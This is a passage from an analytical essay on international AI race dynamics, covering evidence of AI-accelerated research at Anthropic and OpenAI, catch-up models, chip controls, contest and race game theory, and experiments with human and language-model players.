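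Eth and Davidson also examine two obstacles to a runaway loop. Training a new system from scratch takes months, and testing ideas often requires a lot of computing power. They do not expect either to rule out such a loop, because more efficient algorithms could reduce both. In *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?*, Davidson and Houlden build a simulation on this argument. Its settings include how much is lost when many AI researchers work in parallel and how far software can improve before it reaches its limits, which would end even a loop that runs away at first.

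This kind of acceleration widens the gap in capability even if the follower stays on the same path, six months behind. In the example where successive doublings take twelve, nine and just under seven months, the leader is 41 percent more capable than the follower at the end of the first year and 2.2 times as capable by month 33.

#### Evidence from Anthropic

The best evidence that the loop has started comes from an assessment METR published in November 2026, after about eleven weeks of access to Anthropic's internal data. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes its main findings in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, AI improving AI). METR found that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. It was confident that faster growth in training compute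 was not the cause.

According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR attributed about 80 percent of the speed-up to the use of AI, with a lot of uncertainty. If the pace has doubled, AI alone would have made it about 1.8 times as fast as before. METR itself pointed out that the comparison is weakened because the benchmarks cover tasks that are easy to check and because progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders have to take part of the conclusion on trust.

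Staff at Anthropic estimated that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive, which METR treated as very weak evidence. Even if they were right, the company would not necessarily move 12 times as fast. If AI made half of the work 12 times as fast and left the other half unchanged, research as a whole would go only 1.85 times as fast. The amount of code that Anthropic's staff produce had risen eightfold, and Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, infers from this that each researcher's effective output had more than doubled, but others at METR disagree.

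#### Evidence from OpenAI, and the bottlenecks

Agents are doing more of the research at OpenAI, but their success varies by type of task. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the share of two-to-four-hour tasks that agents completed on their own rose from 23 percent in March to 46 percent in October. For four-to-eight-hour tasks, it rose from 13 to 35 percent. Agents succeeded at 79 percent of jobs that involved monitoring a training run, but only 25 percent of those that involved writing code to serve models to users.

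iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news story on the report, notes that part of the rise may reflect a change in which tasks researchers hand over. It also gives figures that suggest a much smaller speed-up than at Anthropic. OpenAI measured progress of 16.4 points a year on a general index of capabilities since August 2025. That is 17 percent faster than the 14 points a year that the research group Epoch AI estimated for the period since late 2024, though the periods differ. Researchers also told OpenAI that people had supplied most of the main ideas behind its latest models.

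Faster progress can have other explanations. OpenAI's models began to improve much faster at predicting text in 2026, and the company attributed this mainly to long-term research and spending on compute, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*. Epoch AI found an acceleration in three of four measures of capability, apparently driven by reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. A new technique like this can speed up progress without any loop. Naam writes in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that between June and October, the length of real research tasks that agents can handle at OpenAI grew far more slowly than benchmark trends would suggest.

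As AI takes over the easy parts of research, the remaining parts take up more of researchers' time. OpenAI expects that hard-to-automate tasks and compute may be constraints, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026). Catalini, Hui and Wu argue in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) that the scarce resource will be people's capacity to check what AI produces. METR saw no sign of a serious bottleneck at Anthropic in the next twelve months, but had little confidence in that finding. AI very probably speeds up AI research now, but there is much weaker evidence that each improvement makes the next one come sooner, which a runaway loop requires.

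#### What this means for the gap

Both companies are American, so their figures are only indirect evidence about a gap between countries. But a faster pace matters even if every country speeds up equally. When a year contains two years' worth of progress, the leader's extra investment has twice the effect, so *a* doubles. If *a* rises from 0.5 to 1, with *t* at 1 and *d* at 0.6, the log gap goes from shrinking by 10 percent a year to growing by 40 percent a year.

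The leader may also gain more than its followers. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, the models behind Anthropic's speed-up were unreleased, so rivals could not use them. Agents are also expensive. At list prices, the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth a day in October, and the heaviest-using tenth each used at least $23,000 worth. A developer with less income can buy less of this help, so research depends more on income than it did when salaries were the main expense.

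All of this assumes that followers keep catching up at the same speed as before. They may catch up faster, because they can use AI in their own research and learn from the leader how to use it better. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave the risk of such learning as one reason for the redactions in METR's report. In a statement quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, he wrote that revealing what drives the speed-up "risks handing out a road map for others to go faster".

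## Choosing how followers catch up

In the minimal model, the follower closes a fixed fraction, *d*, of the log gap every year. A modeller could instead make the follower repeat the leader's path after a fixed delay, or let catch-up strengthen as the gap widens. These rules can look alike during a few years of steady growth but give very different results once growth speeds up.

### Fractions, delays and distance

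A yearly catch-up fraction is easier to picture as a half-life, the time it takes to halve the log gap when nothing else affects it. If catch-up is continuous, the half-life is 0.69 divided by the yearly rate, so 14 percent a year means about five years. If a model applies the whole 14 percent once a year, the half-life is 4.6 years. Catch-up was much faster in the minimal model, with a half-life of just under two years when *d* is 0.3 and about nine months when *d* is 0.6.

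Catch-up rates estimated from historical gaps already reflect the leader's feedback. With *d* at 0.6 and *a* × *t* at 0.5, the log gap shrinks by only 10 percent a year, a half-life of 6.6 years. A modeller who used this slower, observed rate as *d* and then added feedback would count the feedback twice.

Under a fixed delay of, say, one year, the follower reaches each level a year after the leader. The ratio of the leader's level to the follower's is therefore the factor by which the leader has grown in the past year.

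A follower that closes a fixed fraction of the gap each year can end up a fixed number of years behind. Suppose it does no research of its own and copies continuously, closing 14 percent of the log gap a year. If the leader grows steadily, the follower falls back until copying makes it grow as fast as the leader, and it then stays 1/*d* years behind, or about seven. This delay doesn't depend on the leader's growth rate, but the difference in capability does. A leader growing by 3 percent a year is only 24 percent ahead, while one that doubles every year is about 140 times as capable as the follower.

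Catch-up may also strengthen with distance, since a follower far behind has more to copy and can avoid more of the leader's dead ends. If *d* equals the log gap instead of staying constant, with *a* × *t* still at 0.5, the size of the starting lead determines whether it grows or shrinks. A 10 percent lead grows and a twofold lead shrinks, and both settle at a leader-to-follower ratio of 1.65. With two followers and *t* at 1, the leader ends up with 45 percent of returns and each follower with 27 percent. The three-way race lasts without a rule like Montgomery's freeze at a billion.

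Catch-up could plausibly weaken instead as the gap widens, because a country that is too far behind may lack the engineers or chips to use what it copies. In that case, a lead that passes a certain size keeps growing.

### A fixed delay when growth speeds up

If both countries grow by 3 percent a year, a one-year delay keeps the leader 3 percent ahead indefinitely. The lead widens if output instead grows in proportion to 1/(*T* − time), where *T* is the date at which the formula reaches infinity. No economy could follow the formula all the way to *T*, but it describes growth in which each doubling takes half as long as the last. When the leader has *x* years left before *T*, a follower one year behind has *x* + 1, so the leader's output is (*x* + 1)/*x* times the follower's.

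| Time left before *T* | Time the next doubling takes | Leader's output relative to the follower's | Leader's share of their combined output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 5 years | 1.1 | 52% |
| 1 year | 6 months | 2 | 67% |
| About 5 weeks | 2 to 3 weeks | 11 | 92% |
| 4 days | 2 days | 92 | 99% |

The follower grows faster than ever throughout and is never more than a year late.

### Could one country outgrow the rest?

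Davidson, who also worked on the software feedback loop with Eth and Houlden, applies this reasoning to whole economies in *could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, published by the research group Forethought in August 2025. Once AI and robots can do all kinds of work, a country can turn its output into more workers, who produce more output. If *Y*₀ is a country's starting output and *k* a constant, its output at time *t* is

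*Y* = *Y*₀/(1 − *kY*₀*t*)

This is the curve from the table, with *T* equal to 1/(*kY*₀). A larger economy has an earlier *T*, so two countries with the same *k* follow the same path with a fixed delay between them.

In Davidson's example, the leader's economy is 50 percent larger than the follower's. At today's growth of about 3 percent a year, that puts it 14 years ahead. If output later doubles every two years, a 14-year lead equals seven doublings, which makes the leader's economy 128 times as large as the follower's and gives it over 99 percent of their combined output.

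That calculation requires two-year doublings for the full 14 years. On the accelerating curve, the leader is only 4.5 times as large when the next doubling takes two years, and it doesn't reach 99 percent until doublings take less than a month. So the argument holds only if fast growth outlasts the delay or there is a short burst of extreme growth. Davidson considers doublings within weeks plausible at the limits of technology, but acknowledges that most economists don't expect AGI to speed up growth much.

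#### The conditions

The United States produces about a quarter of world output. If the countries that produce the rest traded with one another, they would grow faster than the United States could alone. Davidson therefore concludes that a country or trading bloc needs more than half of world output to outgrow the rest. He thinks the United States could reach that share, since Britain's share rose eightfold between 1500 and 1900, and a similar rise would give the United States about 70 percent. The comparison is weak, because Britain started from 1 percent and took four centuries. But the United States and its allies together already produce slightly more than half.

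Ending trade would also temporarily reduce the leader's output. No country can make advanced chips alone, so a sudden end to trade might cut every country's output to a third of its previous level. If output doubled every year, the leader would recover in under two years, and it could reduce the loss by withdrawing from trade gradually.

A bloc that outgrew the rest would also set an awkward precedent, because a majority within it could later outgrow the minority in the same way. Davidson replies that a shared ideology or binding commitments might hold the bloc together, and that a single country's government could prevent such a split.

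Davidson finds the spread of technology the hardest objection to answer. American companies would compete to sell AI abroad, where most of the world's factories and workers are. If American AI showed German workers how to build robots in their own factories, those robots could build more robots there. To stop this, the US government would have to block sales that make its own companies rich. Davidson thinks the most likely route is for the United States and its allies to extend their controls on AI chips to outgrow authoritarian countries.

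His second argument concerns unclaimed resources, above all in space. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a country that took most of the rest would dwarf every economy on the planet. Claiming these resources could also preserve a lead after growth stops, when the delay in the first argument no longer matters. If the leader reaches the limits of technology, the follower gets there 14 years later and draws level, unless the leader has used its advantage to claim resources that cannot be copied. Davidson is unsure whether a country with 60 percent of world output could claim much more than 60 percent of those resources.

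#### The replies

Discussion of the essay was mostly about whether copying would speed up along with invention. The answer strongly affects the formula's result. If the delay is always a tenth of the time left before *T*, the ratio stays at 1.1 as the delay falls from a year to about five weeks and then to four days.

The critic who argued that copying happens at a human pace assumed that followers would lack comparable AI, while Davidson assumed they could rent American AI or use slightly older Chinese systems. He saw no reason why AI should speed up copying a finished product less than designing it. He later accepted that in a very rapid software explosion, six months might bring a millionfold increase in effective computing power, which could leave followers too slow even at copying. But he expected the explosion to end eventually, after which followers would have equally good AI and perhaps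 years to expand their industry. The critic expected the leader to control more than half of the relevant industry by then.

They also disagreed about suppliers. ASML, the Dutch company whose machines print the most advanced chips, could refuse the leader's terms, wait six months and deal with a rival. Davidson thought this would give such companies a large part of the gains. The critic thought a superintelligent AI could get around them, for example by buying out their suppliers or hiring away their staff.

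The essay deliberately leaves out military intervention. One participant objected that a larger economy does not give a country control over a nuclear-armed rival. The American economy is 15 times the size of Russia's and about a thousand times the size of North Korea's, yet the United States cannot dictate to either. Davidson accepted that the essay had overlooked this. Another reply was that such a large economic lead would eventually give the leader the technology to disarm a nuclear rival, but this claim is much more speculative than the argument about growth.

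### How far behind the followers are now

Most measurements compare closed models, which people can use only through the developer, with open-weight models, which anyone can download. The leading closed models are American and the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, so the comparison is a rough guide to the gap between the two countries.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures an open-weight model's delay as the number of days since a public closed model first reached its score on a general index. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Kimi was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November, and the delay grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model appears. A model of the race that uses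 a fixed delay smooths out these rises and drops. The true delay would be longer if developers reached the same scores earlier with private models, which they may have done.

Open-weight models lag further behind closed ones in cybersecurity than in general capability, where Epoch AI found an average delay of four months for January to May 2026. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry reports an October 2026 comparison by Epoch AI in which the best open-weight model was China's GLM-5.3. It scored 160, between closed models from March (157) and April (162) (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The best closed models had reached 171 by then, though some of these scores rest on only a few tests.

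The choice of test matters about as much as the choice of model. *How far behind are open models?* compares 17 benchmarks and finds that open models lag by four to six months on public benchmarks, but by eight to ten months on those with private questions. Developers can tune a model to public tests, so the private results are probably a better guide to how well it handles unfamiliar work.

Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) measures the length of task, in human working time, that models can complete with a 50% success rate, and puts open models 4.4 months behind closed ones. This length doubles every 5.5 months for closed models, so they can handle tasks 1.74 times as long as open models can. If the doubling time halved, the same 4.4-month delay would mean they could handle tasks three times as long. Mowshowitz makes the same point in *On Kimi K3*, noting that K3 was fewer months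 behind than its predecessors but that "the months are denser now".

Mozilla, which advocates open models, also found that the task length of open models doubles every 3.9 months. If both trends continued, open models would overtake closed ones in about eleven months. But the trend for open models partly reflects copying, and a follower that relies on copying has to slow down as it approaches the leader.

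The delay also matters to people who want the leader to slow down. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, quotes Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, as writing that democracies can slow down only by as much as their companies' lead. That limit applies only if the follower does its own research, since a follower that only copies never gets ahead. Qian found that people in Washington who wanted a larger lead before slowing down could not say how large it should be.

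### Why chips and deployment take longer

A country can download a model in hours, but it has to make or buy the chips to run it. Mozilla's setup for Kimi K3 needs at least 64 specialised AI chips, according to *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* (Tom's Hardware). The best open model that fits on a single server scored 10 points below the top of the index, and the best that fits on a single chip scored 23 points below. These gaps are larger than the four-month gap in the article's title, which is measured between models running on somebody else's hardware.

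Qian identifies the supply of advanced chips and memory as China's main limit. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, which helps it run less efficient chips but cannot replace the advanced ones it lacks.

Suppose a follower matches the leader's best AI model after three months but has a fifth of the computing power. It can then run only about a fifth as many copies. In Davidson's argument, AI does the work, so the number of copies matters as much as their quality, and the follower's economy could be much further behind than its AI models. A race model should therefore have separate catch-up rules for knowledge and computing power. If a single number represents capability, a three-month delay implies that the follower also catches up in chips, factories and customers in that time.

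Income can also lag. In August 2026, eight of the ten most used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace that connects developers to many models, were open-weight. But closed providers took 96 percent of the revenue between May and September 2025. Because the periods differ, this doesn't establish that heavy use brings in little money, but it is a reason not to infer a country's income from the quality or popularity of its models.

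### Chip controls

In November 2026 the United States tightened its rules on renting computing power to Chinese companies, which had been using advanced chips in data centres elsewhere in Asia. According to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, the restrictions left data centres in the region with unused capacity, and Zhipu, the developer of GLM, reportedly delayed its releases. American companies have also made it harder to train a model on the outputs of a better one, a method called distillation. The article gives an estimate that the delay could grow to nine months, up from three to six.

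At Mozilla's doubling time for closed models, a nine-month delay would mean a ratio of 3.1 instead of 1.74. But a delay cannot grow by more than a day per day, even if the follower makes no progress, so on Raschka's measure, Chinese models could not be nine months behind before June 2027. A simulation that raises the delay from four months to nine overnight makes the follower lose capability it already has.

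Curbs on distillation slow copying, which lowers *d*. Restrictions on chips limit what a follower can do with its money, which lowers *a* for that country, and they also make copied knowledge harder to use. The effect of chip restrictions may change over time, since DeepSeek is moving to chips from the Chinese company Huawei. If the restrictions hasten the development of those chips, they could slow catch-up for some years and speed it up later, which a fixed value of *d* cannot represent.

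### Sharing knowledge on purpose

A leader may also choose to help a follower. Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, model two states that accumulate discoveries towards transformative AI, which a state reaches at an unknown level of knowledge. In each period, a state decides whether to fund research, which may produce a discovery but may also cause an accident that harms both states. The leader can then share some of its knowledge. Stafford and Trager count refraining from export controls as one way to do this.

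In the cooperative equilibrium, the follower gives up research and the leader hands over one older discovery for every new one it makes. If either side breaks the deal, both race from then on. The deal keeps the gap at a fixed number of discoveries, rather than a fixed ratio. If the leader has a 40 percent chance of a discovery per period, a follower two discoveries behind is five periods behind on average.

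Paying the follower to stay out would not work as well. Once the leader was far enough ahead, the follower could no longer threaten to race, so the leader would stop paying. The follower can foresee this and would refuse the deal. A single large payment would also fail, because the follower could take the money and race anyway. Sharing knowledge keeps the follower close enough to resume the race, so the leader continues to have a reason to keep its promise.

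Whether the deal is possible depends on the gap. If ordinary AI advances bring little benefit, a distant follower either accepts sharing or drops out without it. If they bring larger benefits and the breakthrough matters a great deal, the deal sometimes requires a gap that is neither too small nor too large. In one of Stafford and Trager's examples, both states cooperate when the gap is two discoveries. At one, the follower prefers to race because it has a good chance of winning, while at three or more the leader prefers to race because it has little to fear. In that example, export controls that widened the gap from two discoveries to three would end the leader's interest in sharing and start the race.

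## Choosing how countries decide what to invest

In Stafford and Trager's model, states choose whatever serves them best, whereas countries in the minimal model and in Montgomery's simulation follow fixed rules. Under fixed rules, every country stays in the race unless the modeller adds a rule for leaving. A country that compares costs and benefits may decide to invest nothing, which alone can leave only a few countries in the race.

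### An oligopoly from cost differences alone

In economics, a contest is a competition in which players spend effort to win a prize. In the standard version, a country's chance of winning equals its share of total effort. Suppose five countries compete once for a prize worth 100, and a unit of effort costs them 1, 1.1, 1.5, 2 and 3. The costs might differ because electricity prices or the supply of engineers vary between countries. No country starts ahead, and the example has no feedback or catch-up.

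Let *V* be the prize, *X* the total effort and *p* a country's chance of winning. One more small unit of effort raises the country's chance by (1 − *p*)/*X*, which is worth *V*(1 − *p*)/*X*. The country keeps adding effort until this equals its unit cost, *c*, so

*p* = 1 − *cX*/*V*

The chances of the *n* countries that invest must add up to 1. If *C* is the sum of their unit costs, it follows that *X* = (*n* − 1)*V*/*C*, and therefore

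*p* = 1 − *c*(*n* − 1)/*C*

For a country that has invested nothing, *p* is 0, so its first unit of effort is worth *V*/*X*. This equals *C*/(*n* − 1), the sum of the active countries' costs divided by one less than their number. The country enters only if its own cost is below this limit. With the first three countries active, the limit is 3.6/2, or 1.8, so the countries with costs of 2 and 3 stay out.

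| Unit cost | Chance if all spend the same amount of money | Chance in equilibrium | Chance in equilibrium if the fourth country's cost falls to 1.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29% | 44% | 42% |
| 1.1 | 27% | 39% | 37% |
| 1.5 | 20% | 17% | 13% |
| 2 | 15% | 0% | 8% |
| 3 | 10% | 0% | 0% |

Under a fixed rule of equal spending, all five countries have a real chance. In equilibrium only three do, because the countries have different costs. If all five had the same cost, all would enter and each would have a 20 percent chance.

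The entry condition doesn't depend on the size of the prize. If the prize doubles for everyone, the three active countries double their effort and the other two still stay out. But a country that values the prize more than its rivals do behaves as if its costs were lower. If the fourth country, with a cost of 2, values the prize at 125 while the others value it at 100, it behaves as if its cost were 1.6, so it enters. A government that sees AI as a matter of national survival might therefore stay in a race that a firm with the same costs would leave.

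The prize also matters if countries have to pay a fixed amount before they can compete. After paying for its effort, each country keeps *p*² × *V* on average, which is 19.8, 15.1 and 2.8 for the three active countries. An entry cost of 5 would drive out the third country, but that country would come back if the prize rose to 200, because its average gain would then be 5.6.

*Suppression and Empowerment in Contests* (Sorokin and Matros, 2026) shows that, under the standard formula for the chance of winning, a leader's extra effort always reduces how much the follower gains from extra effort. If the follower supplies 1 unit of effort and the leader 2, a little more effort raises the follower's chance of winning at a rate of 22 percentage points per unit. If the leader supplies 3, the rate falls to 19 points. This fits a race in which patents or secrecy protect the leader's results. Where research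 leaks, the leader's work may make the follower's more productive, and Sorokin and Matros use a different formula that allows for this. They conclude that several familiar results of contest theory depend on the standard formula. Their contest has only two players, who choose once, so it can't show whether leaks would let the fourth and fifth countries enter the race.

### When the race takes time

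In a longer race, countries can see who is ahead and change their plans. Fudenberg and colleagues found that a tiny head start can then be enough to end the competition. In their first example, two firms work towards a patent at the same fixed pace, but one starts slightly later. A firm's chance of discovery rises with its experience. A firm working alone would make a profit, but both would expect a loss if they continued until one succeeded.

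Research loses money early on and becomes worthwhile as experience grows. The first firm is therefore the first to reach the point where continuing is worthwhile even against a rival. The second firm would still expect a loss at that point, so it would quit. Both firms can foresee this, so the second quits immediately, even if its chance of winning is almost as good as the first's.

The result changes if each firm learns of its rival's progress one period late. Suppose the prize is 100, and a firm can take one step for 8 or two steps for 20. The leader needs one more step and the follower needs two. If the leader always took one step, the follower could tie by taking two. In equilibrium, the leader takes two steps 60 percent of the time and the follower gives up 76 percent of the time, so they tie in about one case in ten. A follower two or more steps behind always gives up. As the delay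 in observing rivals shrinks towards zero, followers give up even when only slightly behind.

In *Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race*, Harris and Vickers (1985) reached a similar result for two players racing to a finishing line. The winner often behaves exactly as if it had no rival, and competition affects its behaviour only in the first stage, if at all. Who wins depends on factors such as how much each player values the prize, how patient it is and how efficiently it makes progress.

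Harris and Vickers added technological uncertainty in *Racing with Uncertainty* (1987). With luck involved, the follower may keep going, but the leader makes more effort, and effort rises as the gap narrows. Grossman and Shapiro found the same pattern in *Dynamic R&D Competition* (1987) for a two-stage race, where the leader does more research and both firms step up their work if the follower draws level.

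In these results, being ahead changes how much a player wants to invest as well as how much it can afford. Fixed rules leave out the change in how much it wants to invest. In the minimal model, this change has the same effect as a higher *t*, so it can turn a shrinking lead into a growing one.

Leaders do not always have more reason to invest than followers. Budd, Harris and Vickers (1993) found in *A Model of the Evolution of Duopoly* that the gap between two firms tends to move in whichever direction raises their combined profits, although other effects can work against this. Suppose the leader earns 60 and the follower 40, and a wider gap would change this to 90 and 20. The leader would gain 30 and the follower would lose 20, so the leader has more reason to widen the gap than the follower has to prevent it. If a wider gap would instead raise the leader's profit only to 70, the leader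 would gain 10 while the follower would still lose 20, so the follower would try harder.

*Investment and Market Dominance* (Athey and Schmutzler, 2001) studies when leaders come to dominate among firms that invest repeatedly. Leads tend to widen when an advantage makes further investment more valuable to the leader and one firm's investment makes its rival's less worthwhile. A country with many users of its AI probably meets the first condition, since each improvement reaches more people. But if followers can copy cheaply, the same money may buy them more progress than it buys the leader.

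### When followers fight back

A follower has reason to stay in the race if it can still become the favourite, perhaps by leapfrogging the leader at a later stage of the research. In Fudenberg and colleagues' examples, having some chance of winning isn't enough to keep a follower in, because two active firms would both expect to lose money. But if the prize is large enough for both to expect a profit, or if they earn revenue along the way, a follower can stay without any prospect of taking the lead.

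Secrecy helps a country that is close behind the leader, because the leader can't tell when to speed up. A country further behind benefits from leaks, as long as it can use what it learns.

The leader may also slow down because further progress is dangerous. In Fudenberg and Koh's game with two firms, disaster becomes possible when the more advanced firm's capability exceeds a safety threshold that rises at a fixed speed. In one possible equilibrium, the leader races to a chosen distance above the threshold and then pauses until the threshold or its rival catches up, while the follower races the whole time. The gap between them can therefore close even when the leader could maintain it.

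Whether firms hold back depends on the risk. Suppose two evenly matched firms' profits would grow by 10 percent a year if both raced, but by 5 percent if both kept pace with safety. If the risk is constant above the threshold, both would be better off keeping pace when racing carries more than a 5 percent yearly chance of disaster. But a firm also gains by getting ahead of its rival, so firms may race even when both would prefer not to. Fudenberg and Koh find that racing is the only equilibrium at low risk, pacing is the only one at high risk, and both are equilibria in between. Hidden progress makes restraint harder, because a firm can build a larger lead before its rival notices. Secrecy may therefore make the race more dangerous, as well as keeping a close follower in it.

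### Games of accelerating or holding back

The best-known games about countries reduce investment to a choice between two speeds. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), models two identical countries that can each develop AGI either at a normal pace or faster, with less attention to risk. The first to reach AGI receives *A* and the other receives *B*. If both choose the same pace, each has a 50 percent chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to *x*. Acceleration by either country lowers both payoffs by *c*, which represents the risk of catastrophe.

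With *A* at 100, *B* at 20 and *x* at 0.3, one country's average payoffs are:

| Own pace | Rival's pace | Payoff if *c* is 10 | Payoff if *c* is 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Normal | 60 | 60 |
| Faster | Normal | 66 | 56 |
| Normal | Faster | 34 | 24 |
| Faster | Faster | 50 | 40 |

When *c* is 10, each country does better by accelerating, whatever its rival does, so both accelerate and end up with 50 instead of 60. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. When *c* is 20, neither country gains by accelerating alone, so both can keep to the normal pace. But if one expects the other to accelerate, it will accelerate too, so the outcome depends on trust. The switch between these two situations occurs where *c* equals (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*), which is 16 here.

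Abraham and colleagues then let the game run for many rounds, with income from ordinary AI progress until AGI arrives. Suppose each country chooses one pace and keeps to it. Let *p* be the probability that AGI doesn't arrive in a given round. While its rival keeps to the normal pace, a country earns *R* per round at the normal pace, or *F* if it accelerates. Both can hold back in equilibrium if

(1 − *p*)/*p* × [(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) − *c*] < *R* − *F*

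With *c* at 10, the expression in square brackets is 6. If AGI has a 10 percent chance of arriving each year, countries have to earn at least 0.67 a year more at the normal pace than by accelerating to keep both from racing. If the chance is 50 percent, they have to earn at least 6 more. In reality, countries may well earn more by accelerating, even before AGI arrives, because a faster developer has better products to sell. That extra income would add to the pressure to race.

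Countries can do better if they respond to each other's past choices. When AGI is probably far off and two cautious countries earn more per round than two accelerating ones, the threat of a permanent race can keep both cautious. This works only if each country can see what the other is doing. In this model, the chance of AGI arriving in a given round is the same whether or not countries accelerate, so accelerating affects which country gets there first but not when AGI arrives.

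*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) allows one country to start ahead. Two countries choose between racing towards superintelligence, AI far beyond human abilities, and pausing to make it safe. In the model, a race carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe, a figure based loosely on surveys of researchers. Four outcomes are possible, depending on the gap between the countries, the winner's advantage, the uncertainty about how to build the technology and how bad losing control would be.

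- If catastrophe is costly enough, both states pause.
- If they are nearly level and fear losing more than catastrophe, both race.
- In some cases either outcome is stable, and the states need to trust each other in order to pause.
- Sometimes the leader pauses while the follower races, hoping to overtake it.

In the last outcome, a follower again makes more effort than the leader. In an extreme case, a follower would certainly lose if it paused and certainly win if it raced. If losing is worth 0 and a safe win is worth 1, racing is worth 0.85 minus 0.15 times how bad catastrophe is. The follower therefore races unless it considers catastrophe more than 5.7 times as bad as winning is good. Roussel and colleagues argue that growing public and expert concern is making a mutual pause more likely. However, public polls are weak evidence of how governments weigh these risks. Two of the researchers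 also work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on developing superintelligence until it is safe.

These games explain why two countries might race although both would prefer not to, but they can't explain how many leaders remain. Abraham and colleagues assume that exactly one of two countries develops AGI. Roussel and colleagues also consider only two states, which they justify by the concentration of computing power and talent. But an investment model would need to explain that concentration. A choice between two speeds also leaves out how much a country spends, so the games can't represent a third country for which competing has become too expensive.

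### How people and language models behave

Some evidence about races with more than two players comes from *Intelligence Rising*, a role-playing game in which teams play the American and Chinese governments and companies such as Alphabet, Microsoft and Tencent. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) reports the impressions of three facilitators after 43 games. Several teams often reached the most advanced AI in the same final turn, so these games had several winners rather than one.

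Followers in these games rarely conceded without resisting. Players often stole research, and in quite a few games the runner-up attacked to stop the leader from finishing. Players put a lot of effort into gathering researchers, data and computing power. No team chose to delay the most advanced AI over safety concerns, although the facilitators offered that choice in almost every game.

The rules may have contributed a lot to the tied finishes. Published research let several companies advance together, and the facilitator could introduce a breakthrough that no team had made. The games also started with few teams, because players without access to advanced research had little influence in earlier trials. The facilitators had written records for only 17 of the 43 games, and most groups included people who worked on AI or were training to do so.

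Domingos and Han ran a more controlled test in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. They paired participants recruited online and analysed the choices of 338 of them. In each round, a player moved one step safely or 1.5 steps unsafely. An unsafe move also earned more immediately. It earned 2.4 rather than 1 if the rival played safe, and 2 rather than 0.6 if the rival didn't. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 percent chance of ending after each one. The player who was ahead at the end won 100, but could lose everything in a setback. The maximum chance of a setback was 10, 60 or 90 percent, which applied only to a winner who had never played safe.

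People behaved quite differently from the theoretical prediction. *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) reconstructs Domingos and Han's evolutionary model, and in that reconstruction unsafe play falls from 98 percent to 2 percent when the maximum risk rises from 60 to 90 percent. The participants' play did not differ significantly between those two levels, and their attitudes to risk, measured before the race, didn't predict their choices.

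Players responded to their rivals. A player who was level with a rival and had just played safe had about 1.8 times the odds of playing unsafe next if the rival had just played unsafe rather than safe. The evidence about position is weaker than the study's title suggests. After both had played safe, each step of lead lowered the odds of unsafe play by about 26 percent, but this result was barely significant and disappeared in an analysis that left out first-round choices. Among players who had just played unsafe while their rival played safe, those with bigger leads did not play more safely. Domingos and Han looked for these patterns only after their planned tests had found nothing.

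The payoffs could also explain why a player who is behind takes risks, even if that player doesn't fear losing. Only a winner or a tied player can suffer a setback, so a player who expects to lose can collect the higher unsafe payoffs at little risk. The experiment can't show whether followers give up as the patent-race models predict, because nobody could leave the race and moving faster had no upfront cost.

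Pham and colleagues had language models play the same race. Over the first five rounds, people played unsafe 56 percent of the time, compared with 17 percent for GPT-5-nano, 33 percent for Claude Opus 5 and 83 percent for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite. In races with three to five players, GPT-5-nano played unsafe 20 percent of the time when it was leading and 33 percent when it was last. When the researchers described the company's executive as more willing to take risks, the rate was higher for leaders (63 percent) than for those in last place (50 percent).

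These results are no guide to how governments would behave. In a separate check, a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time but worked out the next state of the race correctly only 22 percent of the time. Giving it the arithmetic raised its rate of unsafe play from 52 to 61 percent, though this difference could be due to chance. If a modeller used language models to stand in for countries, the result would depend on which model and prompt they chose.

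### Who can pay, and who decides

According to Stanford HAI, private investors put 23 times as much money into American AI companies as into Chinese ones in 2025. These figures exclude government funds and what large companies spend on their own AI. Roussel and colleagues mention that Alibaba alone has announced investments of over $53 billion, more than four times the total for Chinese companies in these figures, though it plans to spread them over several years. Abraham and colleagues cite a 2023 Goldman Sachs projection of $200 billion a year in private investment. American companies alone received 43 percent more than that in 2025.

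The difference in computing capacity is smaller, but still large. In *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) estimate that the United States had 75 percent of the computing power of the world's known AI supercomputers as of March 2025, China had 15 percent, and all other countries had the remaining 10 percent. The data cover only a minority of the world's AI computing and may miss more of China's than of America's, so China's true share could be higher.

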